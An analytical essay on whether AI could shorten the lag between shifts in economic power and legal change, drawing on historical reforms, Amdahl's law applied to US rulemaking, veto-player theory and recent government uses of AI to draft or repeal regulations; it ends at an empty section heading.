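# How advanced AI could speed up institutional and legal change

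## Why political institutions have lagged behind economic power

Political and legal institutions have often changed years or decades after wealth passed into new hands. An institution is a lasting set of rules and the bodies that make and apply them, such as a legislature, a court, or an agency's procedure for issuing regulations. Institutional lag is the time between a shift in economic power and the matching change in those rules. Changing a rule takes a great deal of research, drafting and argument, and AI systems now do a growing share of this work. If reform has been slow because of the labour involved, advanced AI could make it much faster, and the companies that control the most capable systems might benefit first.

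The labour needed to change rules may not have been what held political institutions back. A change can be slow because skilled people need time to prepare it (work time), because the law or the calendar imposes a pause, such as the interval between elections (waiting time), or because a veto player, someone whose consent is required, has not yet agreed (agreement time). Software that drafts a bill in an afternoon shortens the work time, but it does not bring forward an election that is two years away.

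### Reforms that change little

A law can also pass on time and change very little. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) built a mathematical model of how this happens. They distinguish de jure power, which the law assigns (a vote, an office), from de facto power, which comes from money, organisation, force or influence. A reform shifts de jure power, but it also gives those who lose it a reason to build up more de facto power to compensate.

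The model has a small elite, such as landowners, and a much larger group of citizens who work for them. The two sides compete in every period, and the stronger side sets that period's economic rules (free labour markets, or repressive ones that hold wages down) and the next period's political regime (democracy or not). The elite's strength is its members' total spending on informal power, multiplied by φ, the power that each unit of spending buys. The citizens' strength combines their own spending, a random term for how well they happen to organise in that period, and a fixed bonus η that they get only in democracy.

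Citizens, it turns out, spend nothing. Suppose that ten landowners can halve the wages of a thousand workers without any loss of output. Each landowner then gains a hundred times what each worker loses, so a landowner has good reason to pay for politics out of his own pocket and a worker has almost none. All the adjusting therefore happens on the elite's side. Each member spends up to the point where one more unit would bring in exactly one unit of expected benefit. The prize for winning is the same in both regimes, and so is the cost of a unit. If φ is the same too, the elite ends up with the same chance of winning in both, which requires each of its M members to spend more in democracy by exactly this amount:

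θ(D) − θ(N) = η / (φM)

θ(D) and θ(N) are each landowner's spending on political power in democracy and outside it. Suppose democracy gives the citizens 20 units of power, and each unit of spending buys one unit of power. Each of the ten landowners then spends 2 units more under democracy, which offsets the citizens' gain and leaves the odds of low wages unchanged. Acemoglu and Robinson call this invariance.

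Elite spending can fully cancel the power citizens gain from democracy only if φ, the power that elite money buys, is equal in both regimes. If money buys less power in a democracy, the offset is only partial. Over a certain range, a larger η, the formal power democracy gives citizens, can make elite control more likely, because the elite has more to lose from democracy and spends more to prevent it. If η is large enough, though, the elite may stop spending, and democracy becomes permanent. When regimes are harder to change than economic policy, the model can also produce what the two economists call captured democracy, in which elections survive but policy favours the elite even more often than it would without democracy.

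The American South is one example. The end of the Civil War brought abolition and the vote for former slaves, but landowners responded with intimidation, disenfranchisement and limits on workers' freedom to move. The plantation economy of low-wage labour continued. Although the law had changed quickly, effective reform of wages and voting took almost another hundred years.

The model explains why a reform can have little effect, but it can't show how many years a reform takes because it doesn't specify how long a period lasts. It also treats the elite as a fixed group of people, whereas the question about AI concerns a group that is partly new. Its finding that the elite's chance of control rises with φ does still apply. If AI made each dollar of lobbying more effective only for AI's owners, the model would predict more elite control even if no voting rule changed. If AI raised the citizens'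 effectiveness far more than the elite's, the proof that citizens spend nothing would no longer hold.

### Britain's industrial towns, 1793 to 1884

British manufacturing towns had informal power long before they had seats in Parliament. Manchester interests organised economic pressure against a tax on fustian, a cotton cloth, as early as 1774. But according to *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015), by 1832 the rules for electing the House of Commons had not changed for nearly two centuries. At most three percent of the English population could vote, and of the large industrial cities outside London, only Liverpool had its own MPs.

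The case for parliamentary reform, with figures, existed thirty-nine years before the Reform Act of 1832. In 1793 a reform club, the Society of the Friends of the People, offered to prove that thirty-five places with hardly any voters elected seventy members of Parliament, while Leeds, Birmingham and Manchester elected none. This account comes from a 1903 history of the House of Commons, excerpted in Cake of Custom's *From The Unreformed House of Commons by E. and A.G. Porritt (1903)* (2011).

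Once a British government wanted parliamentary reform, drafting the proposals was quick. Earl Grey's Whig ministry took office in November 1830 and, as Thompson notes, made reform its top priority. A committee met in December and delivered its proposals on 14 January 1831. Royal assent came nearly seventeen months later, on 7 June 1832, and most of that time was spent fighting over consent. The Commons approved the first bill by 302 votes to 301 in March 1831. Grey thought that majority too thin to carry the House of Lords, so he asked for an election, which he won. The Lords rejected the second bill in October, and riots followed in Bristol, Nottingham, Birmingham and Derby, according to the University of Warwick. The third bill reached the Commons in December and had twenty-two committee sittings between 20 January and 10 March 1832, according to The Peel Web's timeline. Grey resigned in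 May. After more unrest, King William IV promised to create new pro-reform peers if the bill needed them, and, as UK Parliament's *The Reform Act 1832* explains, Tory peers abstained to avoid that.

The reform took plenty of skilled labour. More than forty commissioners, with a larger staff of surveyors, lithographers and clerks, spent the winter of 1831–32 mapping constituencies. But they did this while the politicians were still fighting, and finishing the maps by Christmas probably would not have persuaded the House of Lords.

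Fear was part of what moved people. Aidt and Franck counted the Swing riots, an uprising of farm labourers in 1830–31, within ten kilometres of each English constituency, and compared the counts with the seats that reformers won in 1831. On their most cautious estimate, the riots account for about half of the rise in the reformers' share since the previous year's election. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) looks instead at how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, and attributes more to peaceful agitation, mass support and party advantage than to unrest. It finds that urban unrest had some influence on members and rural unrest had none. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns voters and the second concerns sitting members. The second also makes it harder to separate work from agreement, because peaceful agitation consists largely of writing, organising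 and persuading, and more of that work might have brought consent sooner.

The Reform Act of 1832 gave 44 seats to 22 larger towns, including Birmingham, Manchester, Leeds and Sheffield, according to The Victorian Web. But it raised the electorate only from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. Most working men waited another thirty-five years or more for the vote. According to UK Parliament's *1832 The Great Reform Act*, the Reform Act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate of England and Wales, from one million men to two million. It also gave the big manufacturing cities more MPs. Agricultural labourers, who had rioted in 1830, got the vote with the third Reform Act in 1884.

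### Two fast cases

Franklin Roosevelt's first hundred days show how fast a legislature can move when opposition has almost disappeared. The economic shock came in 1929, but voters did not elect Roosevelt until November 1932, and under the constitutional calendar of the time he did not take office until 4 March 1933. During those last four months, the banking system came close to collapse. On 9 March Congress received and passed the Emergency Banking Act, and Roosevelt signed it that evening. Most members of the House voted without having seen a printed copy. By mid-June Congress had passed about fifteen major laws.

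Drafting the banking bill took a few days, partly because Treasury officials from the outgoing administration had already worked on emergency measures and stayed on to help. Faster drafting would have saved perhaps those few days. The country had already waited four months between the election and the inauguration, and over three years for a president and a Congress willing to act. The Supreme Court could also still block the new laws. In 1935 it struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, a centrepiece of the hundred days, so some of the time that Congress seemed to have saved on reaching agreement was lost two years later.

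Russia's loans-for-shares sales of 1995–96 needed far less consent to start. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman 2010) describes how the government let selected businessmen manage stakes in twelve large state companies in return for loans of about $800 million. If the government failed to repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the stakes and keep 30 percent of any profit. It did not repay, and the lenders sold the stakes, usually to themselves. The first loan auction took place on 3 November 1995 in a Siberian town whose airport closed that day. The round ended in December, as The Moscow Times reported in *Auctions End on Contentious Note*.

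Skilled work mattered in Russia too, though in a different way from Britain. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, had banned the privatisation of stakes in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed loans with the shares as collateral, which got round the ban without the hostile chamber's consent. Company managers still had a veto in practice. Those who did not want to take part got the first list cut from 43 companies to 16, of which four attracted no bids. The one long pause was deliberate. The loans came before the presidential election of June 1996 and the sales after it, which gave the lenders a strong interest in a Communist defeat. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Anatoly Chubais, who ran privatisation, later defended the deals by arguing that the Communists would have won without them.

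Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but disputes most of the usual account, in which a handful of new tycoons seized the Russian economy in a few months. The auctioned stakes came to 8–10 percent of a very small stock market. Measured against share prices of October 1995, the managers who already ran LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz got a discount of $542 million, while the three best-known outside buyers got $185 million between them. Those outsiders then spent years squeezing out minority shareholders and fighting the old managers for control, so only the transfer of title was fast. Treisman's discounts are based on prices from a young, thinly traded market, and I would not rely on the exact figures, but the gap is large enough that the ranking would hold even with considerable error.

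*Auctions Were Loans for Buddies*, a comment piece published in The Moscow Times at the time, attributed the winners' success to their closeness to the people who ran the state. Organisers disqualified some bidders who had offered far more than the winner, so superior skill does not explain who won.

### The argument to test

An AI owner is a company or person that controls a frontier AI system, one of the most capable in existence, and decides who may use it, when and on what terms. The claim that AI owners could turn faster institutional change into an advantage that others cannot match in time rests on four premises:

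1. Much institutional lag is skilled work.
2. AI can do that work.
3. The other steps, waiting and agreement, do not absorb the time saved.
4. AI owners get the benefit earlier than others, or in greater quantity.

The first three would speed up change for anyone with access to the tools, including trade unions and tenants' groups. The argument that this would concentrate power also depends on the fourth, which could fail even if the others held, for instance if rivals had equally good systems within months.

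The first premise looks weak for large reforms, judging by those of 1832 and 1933, when drafting took weeks or days and winning consent took years. But famous reforms are a poor sample, because most legal change consists of regulations, permits, contracts and lawsuits that rarely cause public unrest, and the share of skilled work there could be much higher. The Russian case suggests that clever work can also make somebody's consent unnecessary, which would satisfy the third premise in a way that faster drafting could not.

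The Intelligence Curse, an essay series on the political effects of replacing human labour with AI, argues that powerful states and companies will have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer need. On this account, the danger is greatest if people lose their leverage while reforms are still under way, especially if a society both notices and undergoes full automation within one election cycle. Courts and legislatures might then move too slowly to check an executive that uses AI.

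The British case gives this worry some support. Farm labourers without a vote could still frighten those who had one, and the manufacturing towns had wealth that Parliament could not ignore for ever. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this means that the random part of citizens' power was sometimes high. The model does not tie that random part to the value of citizens' labour, so the claim that automation would weaken citizens politically is an addition to it. The claim is also contestable, because people without jobs can still riot and, while elections last, can still vote. But if it is right, a lag of thirty-nine years is far more dangerous than it was in 1793, because people would be losing their means of forcing reform while they waited for it.

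## Which parts of institutional delay AI can shorten

How much time AI could save depends on how a procedure's time is divided between work, waiting and reaching agreement. Britain's parliamentary reformers drafted their proposals in weeks and then needed more than a year to get them passed. For an ordinary regulation, agreement could take a much smaller share of the time, because few people outside the affected industry may care enough to fight it.

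Work time includes waiting for skilled workers as well as the work itself. If a draft waits a month because the agency's only economist is busy, a faster economist would shorten that wait too. The three kinds of time sometimes overlap, since a briefing that wins over a minister is both work and persuasion. As a rough test, a step involves work time if ten times as much skilled labour would have finished it sooner.

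### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the relevant argument in 1967 about a different problem, namely how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use extra processors. Let p be the share of the total time that AI can accelerate, and s the factor by which AI accelerates it. If the whole procedure used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The overall gain, known as Amdahl's law, is the old time divided by the new:

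total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a regulation takes 48 months, and 30 percent of that, or 14.4 months, is drafting and analysis. If AI makes this part ten times faster, it takes about 1.4 months. The other 33.6 months don't change, so the regulation takes about 35 months, which is 1.37 times faster overall. Even if AI did the drafting and analysis instantly, the regulation would still take 33.6 months.

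Making the work infinitely fast instead of ten times faster therefore saves only another six weeks. This matters for the argument about AI owners, because a company with a far better system than its rivals would gain very little on this one regulation. Halving the total time is possible only if p, the share of that time spent on work, is at least 50 percent, and cutting the total to a tenth requires at least 90 percent. The United Arab Emirates claims that AI will speed up lawmaking by 70 percent. If that means a 70 percent cut in the time, the claim can be true only if work takes up at least 70 percent of the procedure.

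Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the amount of work stays the same, and either assumption can fail. If analysts do their work while a comment period is running, faster analysts save no time, because the agency has to wait for the period to end anyway. The amount of work can also grow. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that when both sides in a legal dispute get more productive tools, each can demand more of the other. Similarly, if an agency can produce an economic analysis in a day, its critics may respond with ten rival analyses within another day.

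Speed is how soon one change is complete, and volume is how many changes someone pursues at once. In the 48-month example, a team that used to spend 14.4 months on the work for one regulation could now do the work for ten in that time. Each regulation would still take about 35 months, but all ten would be finished together. Waiting periods do little to limit volume, because ten sixty-day comment periods can run at the same time.

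Agreement is harder to reach in parallel because the same few people have to consent to everything. If a reviewer receives ten times as many drafts, either the queue gets longer, which would cancel much of the gain, or each draft gets less attention. Less attention would let more changes through with weaker scrutiny, which could matter more than saving months on a single rule.

### Inside a US federal regulation

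Rulemaking is how a government agency makes binding regulations. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite written comments before issuing the final version. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, added a White House review of significant rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, normally reviews a rule twice, before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version.

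| Step | Kind of time | Legal period |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and drafting of the proposal | Work, with some internal agreement | None, unless a statute sets a deadline |
| White House review, normally twice | Agreement | 90 days each, with extensions |
| Public comment | Waiting | Usually at least 60 days |
| Replies to comments and final text | Work and agreement | None, unless a statute sets a deadline |
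| Delay before taking effect | Waiting | Usually 30 days, or 60 for major rules |
| Court challenge, if anyone sues | Waiting and agreement | No general limit on how long the court takes |

The best measurements of how long US federal rulemaking takes are old. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced 16 significant regulations that four agencies had issued between January 2006 and May 2008. They took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. A Transportation Department rule on human space flight took 11 months to reach the proposal stage and another year to become final. The department's air tour safety rule took 21 months to be proposed and another 40 to become final. The sample does not represent all agencies, and the figures may understate the total time, because officials told GAO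 that staff sometimes worked on an issue for years before the rulemaking formally began.

GAO also asked how many staff hours each rule had taken, but the agencies had almost no usable data, so the 30 percent in the example above is only an illustration. The real share can still be roughly bounded. According to a report published by ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, White House reviews took 50 days on average between 1994 and 2011, and the highest average for any year was 62 days. Two reviews of 50 days and a comment period of 60 days come to 160 days, or about 11 percent of a four-year rulemaking. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on an environmental law blog, reports a similarly small share for the formal reviews alone, between 3 and 9 percent of the total time for the most economically important rules, averaging 5.8 percent.

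So legally required waiting periods don't account for the other 43 months or so. If all of that time were spent on work that AI could do instantly, a four-year regulation would take five months. If most of it were spent getting officials to agree, the saving could be smaller than in the 30 percent example. This range is so wide that any single estimate of how much AI will speed up regulation deserves suspicion.

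The evidence is mixed on how much of this delay AI could shorten. Officials told GAO that long-standing duties to analyse paperwork burdens and effects on small businesses took substantial resources, and AI should be good at much of that analysis. But some of the fourteen milestones the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tracked between the start of a rule and its proposal were management reviews. OIRA can also step in informally at any point, outside the 90-day limit. Agencies take extra steps to head off White House criticism before the formal review begins, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*. They have reason to, since OIRA's reviews led to changes in ten of the twelve rules in GAO's sample that went through them. After one such review, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on dietary supplements required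 companies to keep reserve samples for two years instead of three.

Towns (2009), the congressman who had requested GAO's study, gave the average time per rule for each agency in a letter to the White House budget office. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and was then exempt from OIRA's review, took about one year. The EPA took five and a half years and the FDA seven. The exemption cannot explain the gap of more than four years between the SEC and the others, because formal review takes only a hundred days. Rules on drugs and pollution probably need more scientific evidence. Each average also rests on only four rules, and a single FDA rule that lasted nearly fourteen years accounts for about half of the FDA's total. Still, the SEC average shows that staff with the software of the 2000s could finish a significant regulation in about a year, so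 the legal minimums do not explain the four-year overall average.

### Why consent takes time

In the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of policy change, each veto player accepts a proposal only if that player prefers it to the present rule. The proposals that every veto player would accept form what Tsebelis calls the winset, and the smaller it is, the more stable the present rule.

Suppose a pollution limit has a strictness of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. An environment minister wants 7 and dislikes a limit that is too strict as much as one that is too lax, so she accepts anything between 5 and 9. A finance minister who wants 6 accepts anything between 5 and 7, so the two can agree on anything in that range. If the law also requires the consent of an upper house that wants 4 and accepts only 3 to 5, no change is possible.

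An additional veto player shrinks the winset only if he or she would reject a change that all the others accept. If a third minister who wants 6.5 joins the original two, the winset stays the same, because he accepts everything that both of them accept. Tsebelis calls this absorption. The size of the winset therefore depends largely on how far apart the players' preferences are, not only on how many players there are.

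Tsebelis's theory concerns whether a rule can change, but it has fairly direct implications for how long agreement takes. When the winset is small, negotiators are likely to go through more failed proposals before one passes. When it is empty, more negotiation over the same issue is useless until someone changes position or leaves office. The British reform bill was roughly in that situation in May 1832, until the king's promise to create new peers changed the position of the House of Lords.

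AI could plausibly help where an acceptable deal exists but nobody has found it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the political problems that very fast technological progress would bring, suggests that AI negotiators could exchange secret information, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. A party could then reveal what it would accept without weakening its position. AI might also find trades across several issues, which can produce a deal where none exists on a single issue. The upper house in the example might accept a stricter pollution limit in return for a tax cut that it values more. But if no such trade exists, better negotiators cannot get every veto player to agree, and someone would have to persuade, pressure or replace one of them.

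Waiting can also lengthen agreement time. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. They could therefore agree to share before they know who will build superintelligence first. Once one of them has built it, that country no longer has this reason to share. If this is right, a treaty that is difficult to agree on now could later have no terms that both governments would accept, and faster drafting would not help.

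### Whether slow institutions hold AI back

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse that people and institutions change slowly, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new method first has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work. Their main historical case is electricity, whose effect on productivity stayed hard to find for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, workflows and worker training.

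Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as assessments of criminal risk, and found that most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A survey they cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey is now more than two years old and use has probably risen, so it is weak evidence about the present. Their argument does not depend on AI improving slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they extend it even to AI that improves itself, arguing that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system and that institutions can control deployment.

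MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the combined research effort of AI systems, which depends on how capable the systems are and how many can run, is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. They think a century of technological progress could fit into a decade once AI matches human researchers. Human decisions would not speed up as much, so the effect would be much as if technology advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that treaties and new institutions could still take years to negotiate, even with superintelligent help, and that terms of office would still last for years.

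If technology advanced at ten times its present pace, a regulation that takes 48 months would span as much technical change as now happens in 40 years. In the example where drafting and analysis take 30 percent of the time, making both instant would reduce that only to 28 years' worth. Institutions might therefore take less time to change their rules while the rules fell further behind the technology.

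The forecast could easily be too fast. It depends on AI matching human researchers across nearly all their cognitive work, and on growth continuing long afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow physical experiments by assuming that a century of progress would take ten times more research effort than their basic model implies, but that factor is a judgement and could be far too low. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a weak point, which is its analogy with past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with what came before. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise the opposite tendency, common in speculative writing, to assume that advanced AI will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

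Much of the dispute depends on whether a new technology needs permission before people can use it. A drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug, so a slow regulator delays the drug. A trading firm can often start using a new program at once, so a slow regulator delays only the response to whatever goes wrong. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of successful regulation, regulators introduced new curbs on trading only after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Slow institutions are therefore a reasonable brake on AI in medicine or aviation, but a much poorer one on software for lobbying, persuasion or litigation, which people can mostly start using without permission.

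Government offices may also be slow to adopt AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in early 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public. In Amdahl's law, s therefore depends on the tools an office actually uses, not on the best system available. If lobbyists and law firms adopt AI sooner than the agencies they deal with, requests will increase before the agencies' capacity to answer them does.

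### How fixed the delays are

The 48-month example treats 33.6 months as fixed, but officials can sometimes skip the steps that take up that time. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip advance notice and comment for "good cause", meaning that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An agency can use a similar exception to put a rule into effect without the usual delay. Other statutes contain their own exceptions. In a separate study, GAO analysed 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. For 84 of them, the agencies cited a statute that required or allowed this, dictated the content of the rule, or set a deadline too short for a proposal. The agencies often invited comments on the final rule afterwards but did not always respond.

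The president's own requirements are looser still. The Congressional Research Service observes that they often leave agencies substantial discretion over whether and how to apply them. Comment periods also vary by subject. ACUS's *Rulemaking Requirements from the Executive Office of the President* lists an order that set a minimum of 75 days for comments on certain technical regulations, and another requirement that lets an agency postpone an analysis in an emergency.

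Skipping the proposal can save far more than the sixty days of the comment period, because the agency also skips the replies to comments and one of the White House reviews. In the air tour case, 40 of the 61 months came after the proposal. Some of that work would have been necessary anyway, but an exemption could still have saved more time than drafting the proposal instantly. If someone sues and a court decides that the agency had no good cause for skipping the proposal, the agency may have to start again and lose the time it saved. The rule usually stays in force during the lawsuit unless a court suspends it, and a lawsuit can take a long time in a congested court.

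Governments can also change the set of veto players. In February 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended White House review to independent agencies such as the SEC, and the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) set out their new obligations. The order added a veto player, which a later president could remove with another order. How much agreement time the review adds depends on what the commissioners want. By Tsebelis's absorption rule, it would add little if they already want what the president wants.

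Taking away an institution's veto is much harder when the institution has to consent. The British Parliament Act of 1911 ended the House of Lords' power to block most bills but left it able to delay them for about two years, which Parliament cut to about one year in 1949. In effect, the act replaced the time needed to win the Lords' agreement with a limited waiting period. But the government needed two general elections in 1910 and a threat to create new peers before the Lords accepted the act.

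Finding an exception to a required procedure and writing a justification that survives in court takes skill, and AI can help with both. But only officials can invoke the exception. A trade union or an AI company cannot skip the comment period on its own, however good its legal argument, but an agency head who agrees with the argument often can. Outsiders with capable AI may therefore save the most time by persuading a few officials who can waive the procedure.

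## Laws and regulations drafted with AI

Politicians began submitting AI-written text to their colleagues in 2023. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how the American congressman Ted Lieu used ChatGPT to write a resolution supporting Congress's attention to AI. The same year, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on replacing water meters. ChatGPT had written the ordinance for one of the council's members. It was the first known AI-written law, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders.

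Parliaments as organisations have moved more slowly. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 115 parliaments and parliamentary chambers by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of the world's legislatures. The survey found that 29 percent used AI, mostly for routine tasks such as transcribing debates. Only 3 percent used it to draft bills and manage amendments, though 27 percent planned to. The figures are two years old and may miss members who use chatbots privately, so actual use is probably higher.

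### What AI does at each stage

Drafting usually starts with a search of existing law. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told McQue that she used language models to compare how other states protect the personal data they hold. The comparison led her to a California law. She then consulted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and introduced a bill based on that law.

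A search like this saves time because Priestley could easily check that the Californian law existed and read it. The results of other searches are much harder to check. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) gives the example of an agency lawyer who asks a model whether a draft rule fits past court decisions. The lawyer can quickly verify an answer about one named case, but verifying that the rule fits every relevant case could take as long as doing the research from scratch.

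The drafter also has to choose a policy instrument, such as a ban, a tax or a licensing requirement. There is little evidence that AI helps with this choice. The OECD's *Regulatory design & delivery* lists chatbots that advise officials on designing a regulatory sandbox (a scheme that lets companies test products under relaxed rules) and tools that simulate the effects of a policy. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that language models can supply the policy judgement needed, because text that sounds sensible may not fit the actual problem.

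Writing the text itself is easier, and human drafting is not always good. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that twenty-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them. Bar-Siman-Tov cites research in which language models did worse than expert drafters, but that research predates the strongest models of 2026.

The justification for a regulation is often much longer than the regulation itself. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI that writes first drafts of the notes explaining each clause of a bill. Germany's Federal Statistical Office is developing a system to estimate the cost of complying with a draft law. The US Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the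 repeal documents.

AI may be most useful for checking drafts for mistakes. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI error-finder that flagged a fault in gambling legislation. It had let online casinos avoid tax and was costing the state about €2 million a month. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that checks bills against drafting standards. If a tool catches a fault before the vote, parliament doesn't have to pass a second law to fix it, which could save far more time than writing the draft faster.

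Amendments are the last stage, where AI can both save and create work. Opponents of one bill in the Italian Senate submitted millions of amendments to obstruct it. Senate staff now use AI to group similar amendments and find overlaps. Bar-Siman-Tov describes experiments with ChatGPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a committee chair's tasks, such as deciding whether an amendment is admissible and the order of votes. But he points out that members can use the same models to write more obstructive amendments, so the parliament may end up no faster.

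### The UAE's 70 percent

Governments have announced large savings from AI drafting, but apparently none of the best-known programmes has published a before-and-after comparison of how long a law or regulation takes. The United Arab Emirates has set the most ambitious target. In April 2025 it created a cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, to run a system that would track how laws affect society and suggest changes. Officials projected that this could speed up the legislative cycle by as much as 70 percent, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025).

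The UAE Government (2026) followed this in January with a white paper written with the consultancy PwC and Presight, an Emirati AI company, and launched at Davos. It proposes a "digital twin" of the country's law, a live model that would simulate the economic and social effects of a legal change. Humans would still decide at every critical point. The launch announcement describes how the system should work but gives no figure for time saved.

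A 70 percent cut is possible only if work takes up at least 70 percent of the procedure's time. At exactly 70 percent, AI would have to do that work instantly. If AI makes the work ten times faster, work has to take up at least about 78 percent of the time. The target is easier to reach if officials meant that the process would run at 1.7 times its old speed, which would cut the time by only 41 percent.

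AI is likely to shorten lawmaking by a larger percentage in a cabinet system than in a divided legislature. Suppose a bill needs eight months of research and drafting, and ministers then take two months to agree on it. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times faster, the total falls from 10 months to 2.8, a cut of 72 percent. If the same bill has to pass two hostile chambers and agreement takes sixteen months, the total falls from 24 months to 16.8, a cut of 30 percent. AI saves 7.2 months in both cases, but this is a smaller share of the total when agreement takes longer.

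The Emirati system is close to the cabinet case. Its Federal National Council can discuss bills and suggest changes but cannot block them. Schneier and Sanders still argue in the Schneier on Security essay that drafting is rarely the bottleneck, even when a small group of monarchic elites does the bargaining. They are probably right about laws that divide money or authority between the emirates. If no ruler objects to a technical update to a licensing law, the 70 percent figure is at least arithmetically possible.

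### Gemini at the US Transportation Department

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He also said that the department was "flooding the zone" and that its rules needed only to be "good enough", not perfect or even very good.

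The department's air tour safety rule took 61 months, including 21 to reach the proposal stage. If the department had met Zerzan's 30-day target and the White House had then taken its average of 50 days, the proposal would have appeared in under three months. The whole process would have taken about 43 months, or 30 percent less time.

Gemini's 20 minutes are also a tiny part of the 30 days. The rest is time for people to decide what they want, check the draft and get colleagues to accept it, so a better model would help only if it also sped up the checking or persuading.

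The department's results are much less clear. A staff member told ProPublica that it had used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. In August 2026 the department's plans for AI included sorting public comments by subject and sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a journalists' association's summary of a Bloomberg report. Zerzan had called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted its claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

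### Programmes to cut existing rules

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in 2025, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE promised to save 93 percent of staff hours. That would let the same staff handle about fourteen times as many repeals, but the comment period on each would last as long as before.

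DOGE's planners expected a wave of repeals to reach the White House for review in autumn 2025. It had not arrived when Ascher and Lewis wrote, although agencies did use the software. *FAR from the APA*, a Notice & Comment blog post by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, describes SweetREX, a tool that runs mainly on Gemini and is named after the undergraduate who built it. DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, and reportedly to write every repeal at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Housing staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with its recommendations. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the tool was meant to draft proposed rules, analyse the comments on them and draft the final rules.

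If officials can agree with the software by clicking a button but must write a memo to disagree, busy ones will tend to agree. Part of the time the agency saves then comes from discouraging its own staff from objecting, which has little to do with how well the software drafts.

In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, to find rules they could streamline. The target was to reduce regulation by a third. Ohio began a similar project in 2020, using AI to revise its administrative code, and Jon Husted, then its lieutenant governor, claims that it removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. A word count doesn't show how many obligations were removed, or whether the AI found them faster than lawyers would have, so any figure for Virginia's results will also need careful reading.

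The British government has built two tools for new legislation. Lex helps officials draft it, and Parlex predicts how members of Parliament will react. The OECD describes both but gives no results. Britain has published time savings for another tool, Consult, but it sorts responses to consultations. Parlex is the more unusual of the two drafting tools because it is meant to shorten the time needed to reach agreement. If officials can foresee an objection, they can change a clause before the bill is public, which is much easier than changing it after a minister has defended it. Parlex would help much less with opponents who reject the whole bill.

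### Errors and the duty to give reasons

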